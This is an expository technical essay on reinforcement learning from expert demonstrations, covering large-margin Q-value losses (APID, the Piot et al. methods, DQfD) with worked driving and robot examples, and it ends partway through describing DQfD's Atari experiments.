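# Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations: Raising the Values of Demonstrated Actions, and Why This Cannot Convey Negative Feedback

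## Action values, demonstrations and feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The program might steer a car, move a robot arm or play a video game. It starts with little or no information about which actions lead to high rewards, so learning can take a very long time. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) notes that these algorithms typically need many millions of steps of very poor performance in simulation before they behave well. Many real tasks have no accurate simulator, and a program cannot learn to drive a real car by crashing it repeatedly.

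People often have a record of somebody doing the task reasonably well. Reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations uses such records to shorten the program's search for good actions. Several of its methods adjust the program's estimates of how valuable each action is until the recorded action has a higher estimate than the alternatives. It is much less obvious whether this adjustment can also steer the program away from its own bad actions.

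The expert is the person or program whose actions are recorded as demonstrations. The learner is the program being trained, which most papers call the agent. A teacher is anyone who gives the learner a training signal by hand, which includes both a driver who records a trip for the learner and a passenger who criticizes the car's driving.

### States, rewards and Q-values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out as a loop. At each time step the learner receives a state (a description of its situation) and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a reward (a single number) and a new state. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The designer decides what counts as an action. In driving, it could be a push on the brake pedal, a torque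 at the tyres, a muscle twitch or a decision about which town to drive to.

The rewards define the task, and the learner cannot change them at will. The chapter advises designers to use rewards only to specify what they want achieved, and to put knowledge about how to achieve it in the learner's initial policy or value estimates. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game. A demonstration mostly shows how to achieve a goal, which is one reason to incorporate it into the value estimates.

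The learner's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected value of the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

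A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it assigns one action to each state. The Q-value of an action $a$ in a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Because the Q-value includes what happens after the action, the same swerve by a car can have a much higher Q-value under a careful policy than under a reckless one. The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the highest Q-value that $a$ can have in $s$ under any policy.

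A greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2016), in *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data*, write this as

$$\pi(s) \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{a} Q(s,a)$$

and point out that a policy greedy with respect to $Q^*$ is optimal. A learner with accurate optimal Q-values therefore needs no model of the traffic and no planning. It compares the numbers for the available actions and takes the largest. Only their order within each state affects the choice: a greedy policy treats an action that trails the best by 0.1 exactly like one that trails it by 100.

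### Learning Q-values from experience

The optimal Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the environment. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. When there are finitely many states and actions and $\gamma$ is below 1, exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the equation for every state and action. Solving it outright is rarely practical because it takes full knowledge of the environment and a great deal of computation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of backgammon, where there are about $10^{20}$ states and solving the equation would take thousands of years.

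So learners approximate. They start with rough Q-values, act, and use each observed step to reduce the disagreement between the two sides of the equation. The temporal-difference loss measures that disagreement for a single step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$:

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

In the textbook's example, a can-collecting robot has two states, high and low battery charge. In either state it can search an office for empty cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and on a low charge it can also go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the current Q-value of searching on a high charge is 5.0. The robot searches, collects one can and ends up with a low charge, where its highest Q-value is 6.0, for recharging. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4, so the old estimate was 1.4 too low and the loss is 1.96. One search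 may have been lucky, so the learner uses a step size of 0.1 to move only a tenth of the way to the target, which makes the new Q-value 5.14.

The reward of 1 was the only new information in that calculation. The 6.0 was an estimate that could be badly wrong, and any error in it passes into the Q-value for searching. The Q-value for waiting with a high charge did not change, because the robot did not wait and the step therefore provided no evidence about waiting.

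A robot with two states can keep its Q-values in a table, but a car with a camera has too many possible states for that. A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes in a state and outputs one Q-value for each action. A target network is an older copy of it that supplies the next state's value for the training target. The copy is refreshed only at intervals so that the training target does not shift with every update. A replay buffer stores past steps, which the learner samples for training. Unlike the entries in a table, the network's Q-values all share the same parameters, so updating one can change others that the learner has no evidence about.

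### Four signals and what they refer to

Rewards are one source of information about actions, and teachers can supply others. These sources are easy to confuse because they all become numbers in a training loss.

An environment reward applies only to the step the learner has just taken, and any later consequences are reflected in later rewards. It also doesn't show how the chosen action compares with the alternatives. If searching earns a reward of 1, waiting might have been worth 3, but the learner can find that out only by waiting on another occasion.

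A demonstration consists of a state the expert was in and the action the expert took there. That action is called the demonstrated action, and every other action available in that state is undemonstrated. A demonstration records the expert's behaviour, not the learner's, and may have been made years before the learner first acted. Knox, Taylor and Stone observe in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* that demonstrations typically cover only a small subset of the possible states.

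In a correction, the learner reaches a state through its own actions, and the teacher supplies the action to take there instead, as a driving instructor does by reaching over for the wheel. The best-known algorithm built on this idea is DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), in which the expert specifies what to do in situations outside the expert's own recordings. The drawback, as Hester and colleagues note, is that the expert has to be available during training.

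When a teacher evaluates a learner, the teacher judges an action the learner itself took in a state it reached, and need not propose a better one. Knox and colleagues use TAMER, a framework two of them introduced in 2009, in which a person watches the learner and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. They argue that a key press resembles a Q-value more than a reward, because the person already has the action's longer-term effects in mind. TAMER therefore fits a model to the teacher's judgements and picks the action with the highest predicted judgement. Punishing a particular action the learner took is the clearest case of negative feedback.

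Evaluation may also require less of the teacher. Knox and colleagues suggest that a person can often assess an action's consequences without knowing which action was optimal. This seems right at least for driving, where a passenger who has never held a licence can tell that accelerating towards a parked lorry is a mistake.

Evaluation is not necessarily the better way to teach, though. The same researchers ran a pilot study in which 16 undergraduates trained learners on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and getting an underpowered car up a hill. Each student taught once by demonstration and once by evaluation, and the learners received no environment reward in either case. Demonstration produced the better policies on both tasks, but the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers compared only the results from the method each student used second. On the pole task, 14 of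 the 16 students had started with evaluation. The researchers did not consider statistical significance because there were so few students. I would put little weight on the ranking, and how fast a signal teaches is a separate question from what it can express.

### Reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations

Demonstrations and rewards can work together. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, gave the combination a precise definition under the name reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations, or RLED. The learner has two fixed sets of data. The first consists of sampled steps, each with a state, an action, the reward and the next state:

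$$D_{RL} = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)\}$$

The second consists of states paired with the actions that the expert's policy $\pi_E$ chose in them, without rewards:

$$D_E = \{(s_j, \pi_E(s_j))\}$$

The learner must use both sets together to find an optimal policy for the decision process. In their definition, Piot and colleagues assume that the expert's policy is optimal or close to it.

RLED combines sampled steps with expert demonstrations because each is inadequate alone. A learner with only a small batch of sampled steps has trouble finding a good policy. A learner that only copies the expert does badly in regions the expert never visited, because it ignores how actions lead from one state to the next. It could ask the expert for help in those regions, but the expert would then have to stay available throughout training, which rules out many applications. RLED instead fits the Q-values to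 the rewards through the Bellman equation and to the expert's actions through a large-margin loss. This loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least a set amount.

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning both use demonstrations without any reward from the environment. Imitation learning treats the problem as classification, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct label. This suits tasks for which, as Piot and colleagues noted in 2016, demonstrations are easier to provide than a reward function. But the learner then has no basis for preferring any other action to the expert's. Hester and colleagues likewise criticise DAgger because it can never learn to improve beyond its expert. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to provide that basis by estimating a reward function that would explain the expert's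 behaviour, but it must then solve the resulting decision process to obtain a policy.

Given a log of a careful driver's trips, imitation learning copies the driver's braking, while inverse reinforcement learning infers what the driver was trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations (RLED), the goal is specified in advance, for example through a reward for arriving and a large penalty for a collision, and the log helps the learner reach it with less exploration. Demonstrations help most when rewards are rare. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning, recommends them for tasks that require a long sequence of correct actions before any reward appears. The systems it describes store the expert's steps in a separate replay buffer and mix them with the learner's steps in each training batch.

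Later papers use the term RLED somewhat loosely, differing on whether demonstrations include rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) treats rewards as part of the demonstrations, whereas the 2014 definition leaves them out. *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to accomplish human-level performance* (2022), a study of a virtual foraging task, also places itself within RLED but has only the expert's states and actions. It therefore could not directly apply the algorithm of Hester and colleagues, which needs the rewards along the expert's path. A learner has reason to doubt a demonstrated action if the log shows that it led to a penalty, but without logged rewards it has to assume the expert is competent. In both versions, any recorded rewards are for actions the expert took.

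### A driving example

Suppose that the learner is driving and has something in its path. It can brake, steer left, steer right or accelerate, and its training so far has produced these Q-values for the current state:

| | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Q-value | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

A greedy policy would steer left. The expert, in the same state, brakes, and the recording of that moment goes into the learner's data.

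On this stretch of road, steering left is harmless and accelerating causes a crash, but the learner knows neither fact. Its current Q-value for accelerating is almost as high as the one for braking. The recording of the expert contains only the state and the word "brake", so the learner cannot get either fact from it.

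## The large-margin constraint on Q-values

To train on the recording of the expert braking, a learner needs it in the form of a condition on its Q-values. The obvious condition is that braking should have the highest Q-value in that state. Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, used a slightly stronger one in their algorithm, approximate policy iteration with demonstrations (APID). In every recorded state $s_i$, the demonstrated action $\pi_E(s_i)$ has to lead all the others by at least 1:

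$$Q(s_i,\pi_E(s_i)) - \max_{a\neq\pi_E(s_i)} Q(s_i,a) \;\ge\; 1$$

The car's current Q-values do not satisfy this constraint. The Q-value is 2.0 for braking and 2.3 for steering left, so the left-hand side is −0.3, which is 1.3 less than required.

The required lead is called the margin. With a margin of zero, a learner could meet the condition by giving every action the same Q-value, and a greedy policy could then choose any action instead of braking. The idea comes from classification, with an action's Q-value serving as the score of a label. In *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) trace its use in imitation to 2007 work by Ratliff and colleagues, who found that a positive margin helps the classifier generalise to new inputs.

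### From a hard constraint to a hinge loss

Sometimes no set of Q-values can satisfy the constraint. If the expert braked on one occasion and steered right on another in the same state, each action's Q-value would have to exceed the other's by at least 1. The expert may also have made a mistake that the learner should not copy. Kim and colleagues therefore gave each recording a slack variable $\xi_i \ge 0$, the amount by which the Q-values may fall short of the required margin, and penalized the learner for using it.

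APID is a form of policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates the Q-values of the current policy $\pi$, and the second replaces $\pi$ with the greedy policy for those estimates. The demonstrations enter at the first step, where the learner solves

$$\min_{Q,\;\xi\ge 0}\;\; \|Q - T^{\pi}Q\|_n^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(Q) + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i$$

subject to

$$Q(s_i,\pi_E(s_i)) - \max_{a\neq\pi_E(s_i)} Q(s_i,a) \;\ge\; 1-\xi_i \quad\text{for every recording } i.$$

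The first term is the average squared Bellman error over $n$ sampled steps. $T^{\pi}Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the action $\pi$ would take next, so this term is zero when $Q$ correctly describes the current policy on those steps. The second term penalises complicated functions to prevent overfitting. The third adds up the slack over the $m$ recordings.

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of data. At $\alpha = 0$ the demonstrations have no effect and APID becomes ordinary policy iteration. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the problem becomes pure classification of the expert's actions. A reviewer of *Learning from Limited Demonstrations* asked what would happen with an adversarial demonstrator, and Kim and colleagues replied that one would set $\alpha$ to zero. The reviewer answered that the worrying case is when nobody knows the demonstrations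 are bad. The formula doesn't help in that case, because $\alpha$ has to be set outside it.

The slack variables can be eliminated. Since slack costs something, the learner never uses more than it needs, and the amount it needs for one recording is

$$\xi_i = \max\Big\{0,\; 1 - \Big(Q(s_i,\pi_E(s_i)) - \max_{a\neq\pi_E(s_i)} Q(s_i,a)\Big)\Big\}.$$

This is the hinge loss. It is zero when the lead is at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall, so the car's loss is 1.3. The problem is convex because the objective is quadratic and each constraint is equivalent to a set of linear inequalities, one per alternative action. A solver therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

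### The form used by Piot and colleagues

Piot and colleagues wrote the loss differently in 2014, and most later papers follow their notation. For one recorded state with demonstrated action $a_E$,

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E).$$

The margin function $l(a_E,a)$ is zero for the demonstrated action and positive, usually 1, for every other action. The formula adds this margin to each action's Q-value, takes the highest total, and subtracts the Q-value of the demonstrated action.

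With a margin of 1, this is the hinge loss again. The maximum runs over all the actions, including $a_E$ itself, which has no head start. It therefore equals either $Q(s,a_E)$ or 1 plus the best alternative, whichever is larger:

$$J_E(Q) = \max\Big\{Q(s,a_E),\; 1+\max_{a\neq a_E}Q(s,a)\Big\} - Q(s,a_E) = \max\Big\{0,\; 1-\Big(Q(s,a_E)-\max_{a\neq a_E}Q(s,a)\Big)\Big\}$$

Unlike a single margin, $l$ in the newer notation can depend on the alternative action, so a designer could require the Q-value of braking to exceed that of steering left by at least 0.8 and that of accelerating by at least 5. Piot and colleagues mention using prior knowledge to structure the margin this way. Kim and colleagues considered varying the margin by state, with larger margins at critical moments in safety-critical tasks. In both cases somebody has to know which actions or states are dangerous, because the recording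 does not show this.

### Six updates to the driving example

With a margin of 0.8 for all alternatives, the four totals are 2.0 for braking, 3.1 for steering left, 1.8 for steering right and 2.7 for accelerating. The highest is 3.1, so the loss is 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1.

Only two Q-values appear in that subtraction. Raising the Q-value of braking by a small amount lowers the loss by the same amount, and so does lowering the Q-value of steering left. Small changes to the other two have no effect. The slope of the loss is therefore −1 for braking, +1 for steering left and 0 for the rest. (Strictly, this is a subgradient, because the loss has kinks where two actions tie for the maximum.) The learner moves each Q-value against its slope. With a step size of 0.1 and no rewards, the updates are as follows.

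| Updates made | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Accelerate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

After two updates the greedy policy brakes, and the remaining four updates widen the gap between braking's Q-value and the others. Steering left and accelerating have equal Q-values after the fourth update, so the learner may lower either one next, and the final row is the same whichever it picks. After the sixth update, the loss is zero and the recording has no further effect.

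The Q-value of steering left, which was harmless, fell by 0.5, and the Q-value of accelerating, which would cause a crash, fell by 0.1, so the two ended equal. Steering left fell further only because its value started higher. The value of steering right started more than 0.8 below braking's final value and did not change.

The boosted algorithm that Piot and colleagues built in 2014 shows this selectivity clearly. In each round it trains a small decision tree and subtracts a multiple of the tree's output from the Q-values. For each recorded state, the expert part of the tree's training set contains only two entries, the demonstrated action labelled −1 and the current maximiser labelled +1. When these are the same action, the two entries cancel.

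Every row of the table also adds up to 7.2. The loss depends only on differences between Q-values within a state, so adding 100 to all four would leave it unchanged, and their overall level has to come from rewards. The loss also doesn't link one state's values to the next state's. Hester and colleagues point out that, in their deep version, nothing would make a network trained on this loss alone satisfy the Bellman equation.

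### The cross-entropy alternative

Some methods replace the margin with cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. The learner first turns its Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},$$

and the loss is $-\log p(a_E)$. Hester and colleagues note that Lakshminarayanan, Ozair and Bengio combined this loss with deep Q-learning in 2016. Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations*, used it to train simulated footballers on tracking data from professional players. They reasoned that pushing directly on the demonstrated action's value may be more efficient when demonstrations are scarce.

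The slope of the cross-entropy loss is $p(a_E) - 1$ for the demonstrated action and $p(a)$ for each of the others. In the car's starting state, the probabilities are about 0.28 for braking, 0.37 for steering left, 0.10 for steering right and 0.25 for accelerating. One update with a step size of 0.1 raises the value of braking by 0.072 and lowers the values of the other three by 0.037, 0.010 and 0.025. Every undemonstrated action therefore loses value in proportion to its current probability, which comes from the learner's own estimates. The harmless left turn again loses more value than the crash.

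Cross-entropy also never stops changing the Q-values, because its slope shrinks as the demonstrated action's lead grows but doesn't reach zero at any finite Q-values. In the last row of the table, where the margin loss is zero, braking has a probability of only 0.48, and cross-entropy would keep raising it. The margin loss stops changing the Q-values once the demonstrated action leads by the margin, which matters when rewards are supposed to determine those same values.

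### The current policy and the expert's action

In APID, the Bellman term and the expert term can conflict. The Bellman term fits the Q-values of the current policy, while the constraint in the expert term requires the expert's action to have the highest Q-value. An action that is best for an expert may be a poor choice for a learner that will mishandle the states that follow.

Suppose a car can take a side road, which earns a reward of 5 immediately, or a motorway, which earns nothing at first and then 10 if the car takes the correct exit on the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal Q-value of the motorway is 9, and the expert takes it. The learner's current policy always misses the exit. Under that policy the motorway's Q-value is 0 and the side road's is 5, so an accurate evaluation ranks the side road higher and has a hinge loss of 6. APID therefore has to distort its evaluation,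 ignore the expert, or do some of each.

Piot and colleagues argued in 2014 that this introduces an error into the evaluation step during the first iterations and may slow learning. *Direct Policy Iteration with Demonstrations* (Chemali and Lazaric, 2015) added that the compromise may be a poor estimate of the current policy's value and still fail to satisfy the constraints. The conflict is worst at the start of training, when the demonstrations are most useful, and should weaken as the current policy approaches the expert's, because the expert's action then does have the highest value.

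Piot and colleagues avoided it by dropping the current policy from the formula. Their algorithm minimises the residual of the Bellman optimality equation together with the expert loss:

$$\frac{1}{N_{RL}}\sum_{i}\big|T^{*}Q(s_i,a_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big|^p + \lambda J_E(Q)$$

$T^{*}Q$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, so the target is now $Q^*$. In the example, the optimal Q-value of the motorway is 4 higher than that of the side road, which satisfies a margin of 1. A small residual is also useful in itself, because the distance between $Q$ and $Q^*$ is at most a constant times the residual, divided by $1-\gamma$.

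The new objective is harder to minimise. For a fixed policy, the expression inside the Bellman error is linear in $Q$, so its square is convex. The optimality equation puts a maximum inside the absolute value, which can create several local minima, just as $\big||x|-1\big|$ has minima at 1 and −1. Random transitions also introduce a bias, because squaring a residual computed from a single sampled next state adds the variance of that state's value to the result. Piot and colleagues corrected this bias with a kernel method that averages over similar sampled steps.

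In 2016 Piot and colleagues returned to the problem of local minima. They used a 2014 proof that the residual is a difference of two convex functions to minimise the objective through a series of convex problems. This slightly improved on plain gradient descent. The method usually finds good solutions but rarely guarantees the best one. The two papers also weight their terms differently. The 2016 version puts $\lambda$ on the reward term, so a large $\lambda$ means less trust in the expert.

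The 2014 experiments by Piot and colleagues don't show that the conflict in APID does much damage. APID and the new algorithms performed about equally well on randomly generated decision processes. The new algorithms were clearly better on a simulated three-lane highway, but Piot and colleagues attributed this to representation. APID had to fit a table of 3,645 entries from little data, while the boosted trees selected the few features that mattered.

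Chemali and Lazaric used the expert data to train the policy directly and kept it out of the value estimates. In each iteration, their algorithm samples a set of states, tries every available action in each one and then follows the current policy for a fixed number of steps. It averages the returns over several such trials to estimate each action's Q-value. It labels each state with the best action and gives that label a weight, which in the two-action case they analyse equals the difference between the two estimates. The expert's recordings join the same training set as extra labelled examples, each with a constant weight $\alpha$. A classifier trained on the combined set becomes the next policy.

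Suppose the Q-values estimated from the trials are 2.3 for steering left and 2.0 for braking, and the expert braked in the same state. In a choice between these two actions, steering left has a weight of 0.3 and braking has a weight of $\alpha$. The classifier favours steering left at $\alpha = 0.01$ and braking at $\alpha = 1$. The Q-value estimates are the same in both cases, because the disagreement between the trials and the expert affects only the choice of policy.

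Chemali and Lazaric used this simple structure to bound how far the final policy falls short of optimal over a whole run. They give three bounds, of which the smallest applies. The first depends on the expert's shortfall and on how often the learner departs from the expert. The second depends on the errors made in successive policy improvements, as it would without demonstrations, and the third combines the two kinds of error. But $\alpha$ still affects the errors inside these bounds, so the bounds do not guarantee a good policy when a user puts a large weight on a bad expert. The trials also require the learner to return to a chosen state and try each action from it. This is possible in a simulator, but APID needs only a log of sampled steps.

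### Margins wider than the true action gap

The margin constraint can still conflict with the Bellman equation even when the expert is optimal and the learner's target is $Q^*$ rather than the current policy's Q-function. They conflict whenever the margin exceeds the action gap, the true difference in value between the best action and an alternative.

Take a state with two actions whose true values are 1.00 and 0.95, where the expert correctly chose the first. Let $x$ and $y$ be the learner's Q-values for them. The learner has enough reward data to know both true values and pays the squared error for departing from either. With a margin of 0.8 and a weight of 1 on the margin loss, it minimises

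$$(x-1.00)^2 + (y-0.95)^2 + \max\{0,\; 0.8-(x-y)\}.$$

At the true values, the squared errors are zero and the margin loss is 0.75, because the gap is only 0.05. Moving $x$ up and $y$ down by equal amounts reduces the total loss until the gap reaches 0.8, after a shift of 0.375 each. The minimum is at $x = 1.375$ and $y = 0.575$, with a total loss of about 0.28. Both values are badly wrong, although the expert made no mistake and the reward data were perfect. Lowering the weight on the margin loss reduces these errors. With a weight of 0.2, each value moves by only 0.1.

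The greedy policy in this state does not change, because the first action was already the best. The harm occurs in earlier states. Suppose an earlier state, absent from the recordings, has an action that leads here without any reward on the way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that action is truly worth 0.90, but the Bellman equation now gives it a value of 0.9 × 1.375, or about 1.24. If another action in the earlier state is truly worth 1.10, the learner will wrongly choose the one that leads here, because the margin has inflated the value of the demonstrated state.

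Piot and colleagues argued in 2014 that their constraints are compatible with minimising the optimal Bellman residual because a near-optimal expert satisfies them. This holds for the order of the actions, but $Q^*$ satisfies a margin of 1 only where the action gap is at least 1. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the gap is zero and no positive margin is compatible with $Q^*$. Piot and colleagues justified their slack variables by the possibility of a suboptimal expert, but even an optimal expert makes them necessary wherever the action gap is smaller than the margin.

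Part of the problem is that the margin of 1 comes from classification, where scores have no natural unit and multiplying them all by the same factor can turn any positive lead into a lead of 1. But Q-values are in the units of the reward. If a designer switches from counting fuel costs in pence to counting them in pounds, every action gap shrinks a hundredfold, and a margin of 1 that was negligible before may now be much larger than the rewards.

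Chemali and Lazaric tested the 2014 algorithm of Piot and colleagues on a simulated car that has to reach and hold a target speed. To their surprise, giving the expert data more weight made the results worse, even when the expert was optimal. An overly wide margin would have this effect, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still uses a margin of 1. It applies the margin to demonstrations from a rule-based driving controller, with a filter intended to stop the learner from strictly imitating the controller's poor actions. The share of demonstrations in the training data falls from 0.6 to zero over the first 1,000 episodes. This schedule should limit the distortion, because the margin loss applies only to demonstrations, and later training on rewards alone can bring inflated Q-values back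 down.

### What APID's theorem bounds

Kim and colleagues proved an upper bound on the Bellman error of the Q-values that APID fits in a single evaluation step. The error is averaged over the distribution that produced the reward data, and the bound holds with a probability that the user can choose. The proof assumes independent samples and a class of functions rich enough to contain the true Q-values. To simplify the analysis, it also assumes that the learner knows $T^{\pi}$ exactly, whereas in practice the learner has to estimate it from samples.

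Both of the conflicts described above appear in the bound. Write $h(Q)$ for the average hinge loss of $Q$ over the states the expert visits. Apart from penalties for complexity, the central term is

$$\min\Big\{\,2\alpha\,h(Q^{\pi}),\;\; 2\,\|Q^{\pi_E}-T^{\pi}Q^{\pi_E}\|^2 + 2\alpha\,h(Q^{\pi_E})\Big\}.$$

The first option is the loss from fitting the current policy's true Q-values, which have no Bellman error but may rank the expert's action too low. The second is the loss from fitting the expert's Q-values, which have a Bellman error to the extent that the current policy differs from the expert's. Even for an optimal expert, $h(Q^{\pi_E})$ is positive wherever the action gap is below 1. Both losses can be large if the current policy is far from the expert's and $\alpha$ is large.

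The rest of the bound depends on the amount of data. One term is proportional to $\sqrt{n+m}/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled steps with rewards and $m$ is the number of demonstrations. This factor is about 0.01 with 10,000 sampled steps and 100 demonstrations, but about 1 with 100 sampled steps and 10,000 demonstrations. Another term is proportional to $\alpha/m$, so adding reward data does not reduce it.

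The bound is most informative when reward data far outnumber demonstrations and $\alpha$ is close to zero, but the expert then has little influence. Kim and colleagues say it is not a proper bound when demonstrations dominate. If the current policy is very different from the expert's and there are few sampled steps, its Bellman error is not guaranteed to be small. In that situation, they suggest setting a large $\alpha$ and using a margin-based error bound from classification theory instead.

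## Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations and its results

The early margin-based algorithms worked reasonably well on small problems, but they relied on hand-designed features to describe each state, as Pohlen, Piot and colleagues point out in *Observe and Look Further* (2018), and nobody had applied them to large decision processes. In 2017 Hester and colleagues added the margin loss to a deep Q-network that learns from the pixels of a video game. Their algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), is also not limited to a fixed batch of data. It first trains on recordings of an expert, then plays the game itself and adds its own steps to the data.

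### Pre-training on the recordings

DQfD makes 750,000 updates on demonstrations alone before the learner takes a single action. Each recorded step includes the reward and the next state as well as the expert's action, so the learner can compute temporal-difference losses from the expert's play. Every update reduces a sum of four losses, which Hester and colleagues weighted as follows:

$$J = J_1 + J_{10} + J_E + 10^{-5}\,J_W$$

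$J_1$ is the one-step temporal-difference loss with double Q-learning. The ordinary target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and an estimate is often the highest because it is too high. Double Q-learning reduces this upward bias by choosing the next action with the current network and taking that action's value from the target network.

$J_{10}$ is a temporal-difference loss over ten steps. Its target is the sum of ten discounted rewards and the discounted value of the state that follows them. If the expert scores a point on the tenth step, that reward enters the target for the first step directly, whereas with the one-step loss it moves back one state at a time.

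$J_E$ is the margin loss, with a margin of 0.8. $J_W$ penalises large network weights to reduce overfitting to a small set of recordings.

### What goes wrong without the margin loss

Although the recordings include rewards, the temporal-difference losses are not enough to learn good Q-values from them without a margin, because the target contains a maximum over all the actions in the next state, and the expert tried only one of those actions.

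Suppose a recorded drive passes through state A and then state B. The expert braked in B, and the recorded rewards imply a Q-value of 2.0 for braking there. Nobody accelerated in B, but the network's random starting weights happen to give accelerating a value of 8.0. If the step from A to B earned no reward and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target for the expert's action in A is 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.2. The state before A then gets a target of about 6.5, and so on back through the recording. Only a recorded step in which somebody accelerated in B could correct the 8.0, and there is none, so when pre-training ends, the learner drives to B and accelerates. Double Q-learning doesn't prevent this, because the target network is a copy of the same network and also overvalues accelerating.

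The margin loss removes the error. Let $x$ be the Q-value of braking in B and $y$ the Q-value of accelerating, and suppose the other two actions have low values. The learner now minimises

$$(x-2.0)^2 + \max\{0,\; 0.8-(x-y)\}.$$

The recorded rewards hold $x$ at 2.0, but no reward data hold $y$ up, so $y$ falls to 1.2. The target in A becomes 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, which is correct for a learner that brakes in B. The margin doesn't distort a value learned from rewards here because there were no data on accelerating, but it can distort Q-values when reward data determine the values of both actions.

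Hester and colleagues describe this as grounding the values of unseen actions. But the 1.2 is only a safe placeholder, equal to the value of braking minus the margin. Accelerating would have received the same 1.2 even if it had been an excellent action.

### Switching to interaction

After pre-training, the learner starts to play. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but has a 1% chance of taking a random one. It stores each step in the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, new steps overwrite the learner's oldest ones, but the demonstrations stay permanently.

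Demonstrations also get a bonus when the learner samples steps for training. DQfD uses prioritised replay, which favours steps whose Q-values were far from their targets. The probability of drawing a step is proportional to

$$(|\delta|+\epsilon)^{0.4},$$

where $\delta$ is the step's most recent temporal-difference error and $\epsilon$ is 1.0 for a demonstration but 0.001 for one of the learner's own steps. When both errors are zero, the learner draws the demonstration about 16 times as often. When both errors are 5, it draws the demonstration only 8% more often. The bonus therefore mostly keeps well-learned demonstrations in use. A correction factor gives frequently drawn steps smaller updates, which partly offsets the effect.

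During play, demonstrations still contribute all four losses, but the margin loss never applies to the learner's own steps. This restriction is essential because the only action recorded in those steps is the learner's own. If the car accelerated into an obstacle, a margin loss on that step would require the Q-value of accelerating to exceed every alternative's by 0.8, training the learner to repeat the crash. In DQfD, only the environment's rewards provide evidence about the learner's own actions. Because the network shares its parameters across states, the margin loss can still change Q-values in states the learner reaches, but it uses no information about what the learner did there.

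### The Atari experiments

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 randomly selected Atari games. The state was a stack of four small greyscale images of the screen, and the learner had 18 possible actions, so each step of a demonstration left 17 actions undemonstrated. One person played each game between three and twelve times, which produced between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps per game. The learner then collected about a thousand times as much data by playing.

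"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" compares DQfD with two alternatives, with four runs of each method per game. The baseline was a deep Q-network with double Q-learning, prioritised replay and ten-step returns but no demonstrations. The imitation learner trained only on the expert's actions, using a cross-entropy loss, and never played during training. The researchers tuned all three methods informally on six games and kept those settings for all 42.

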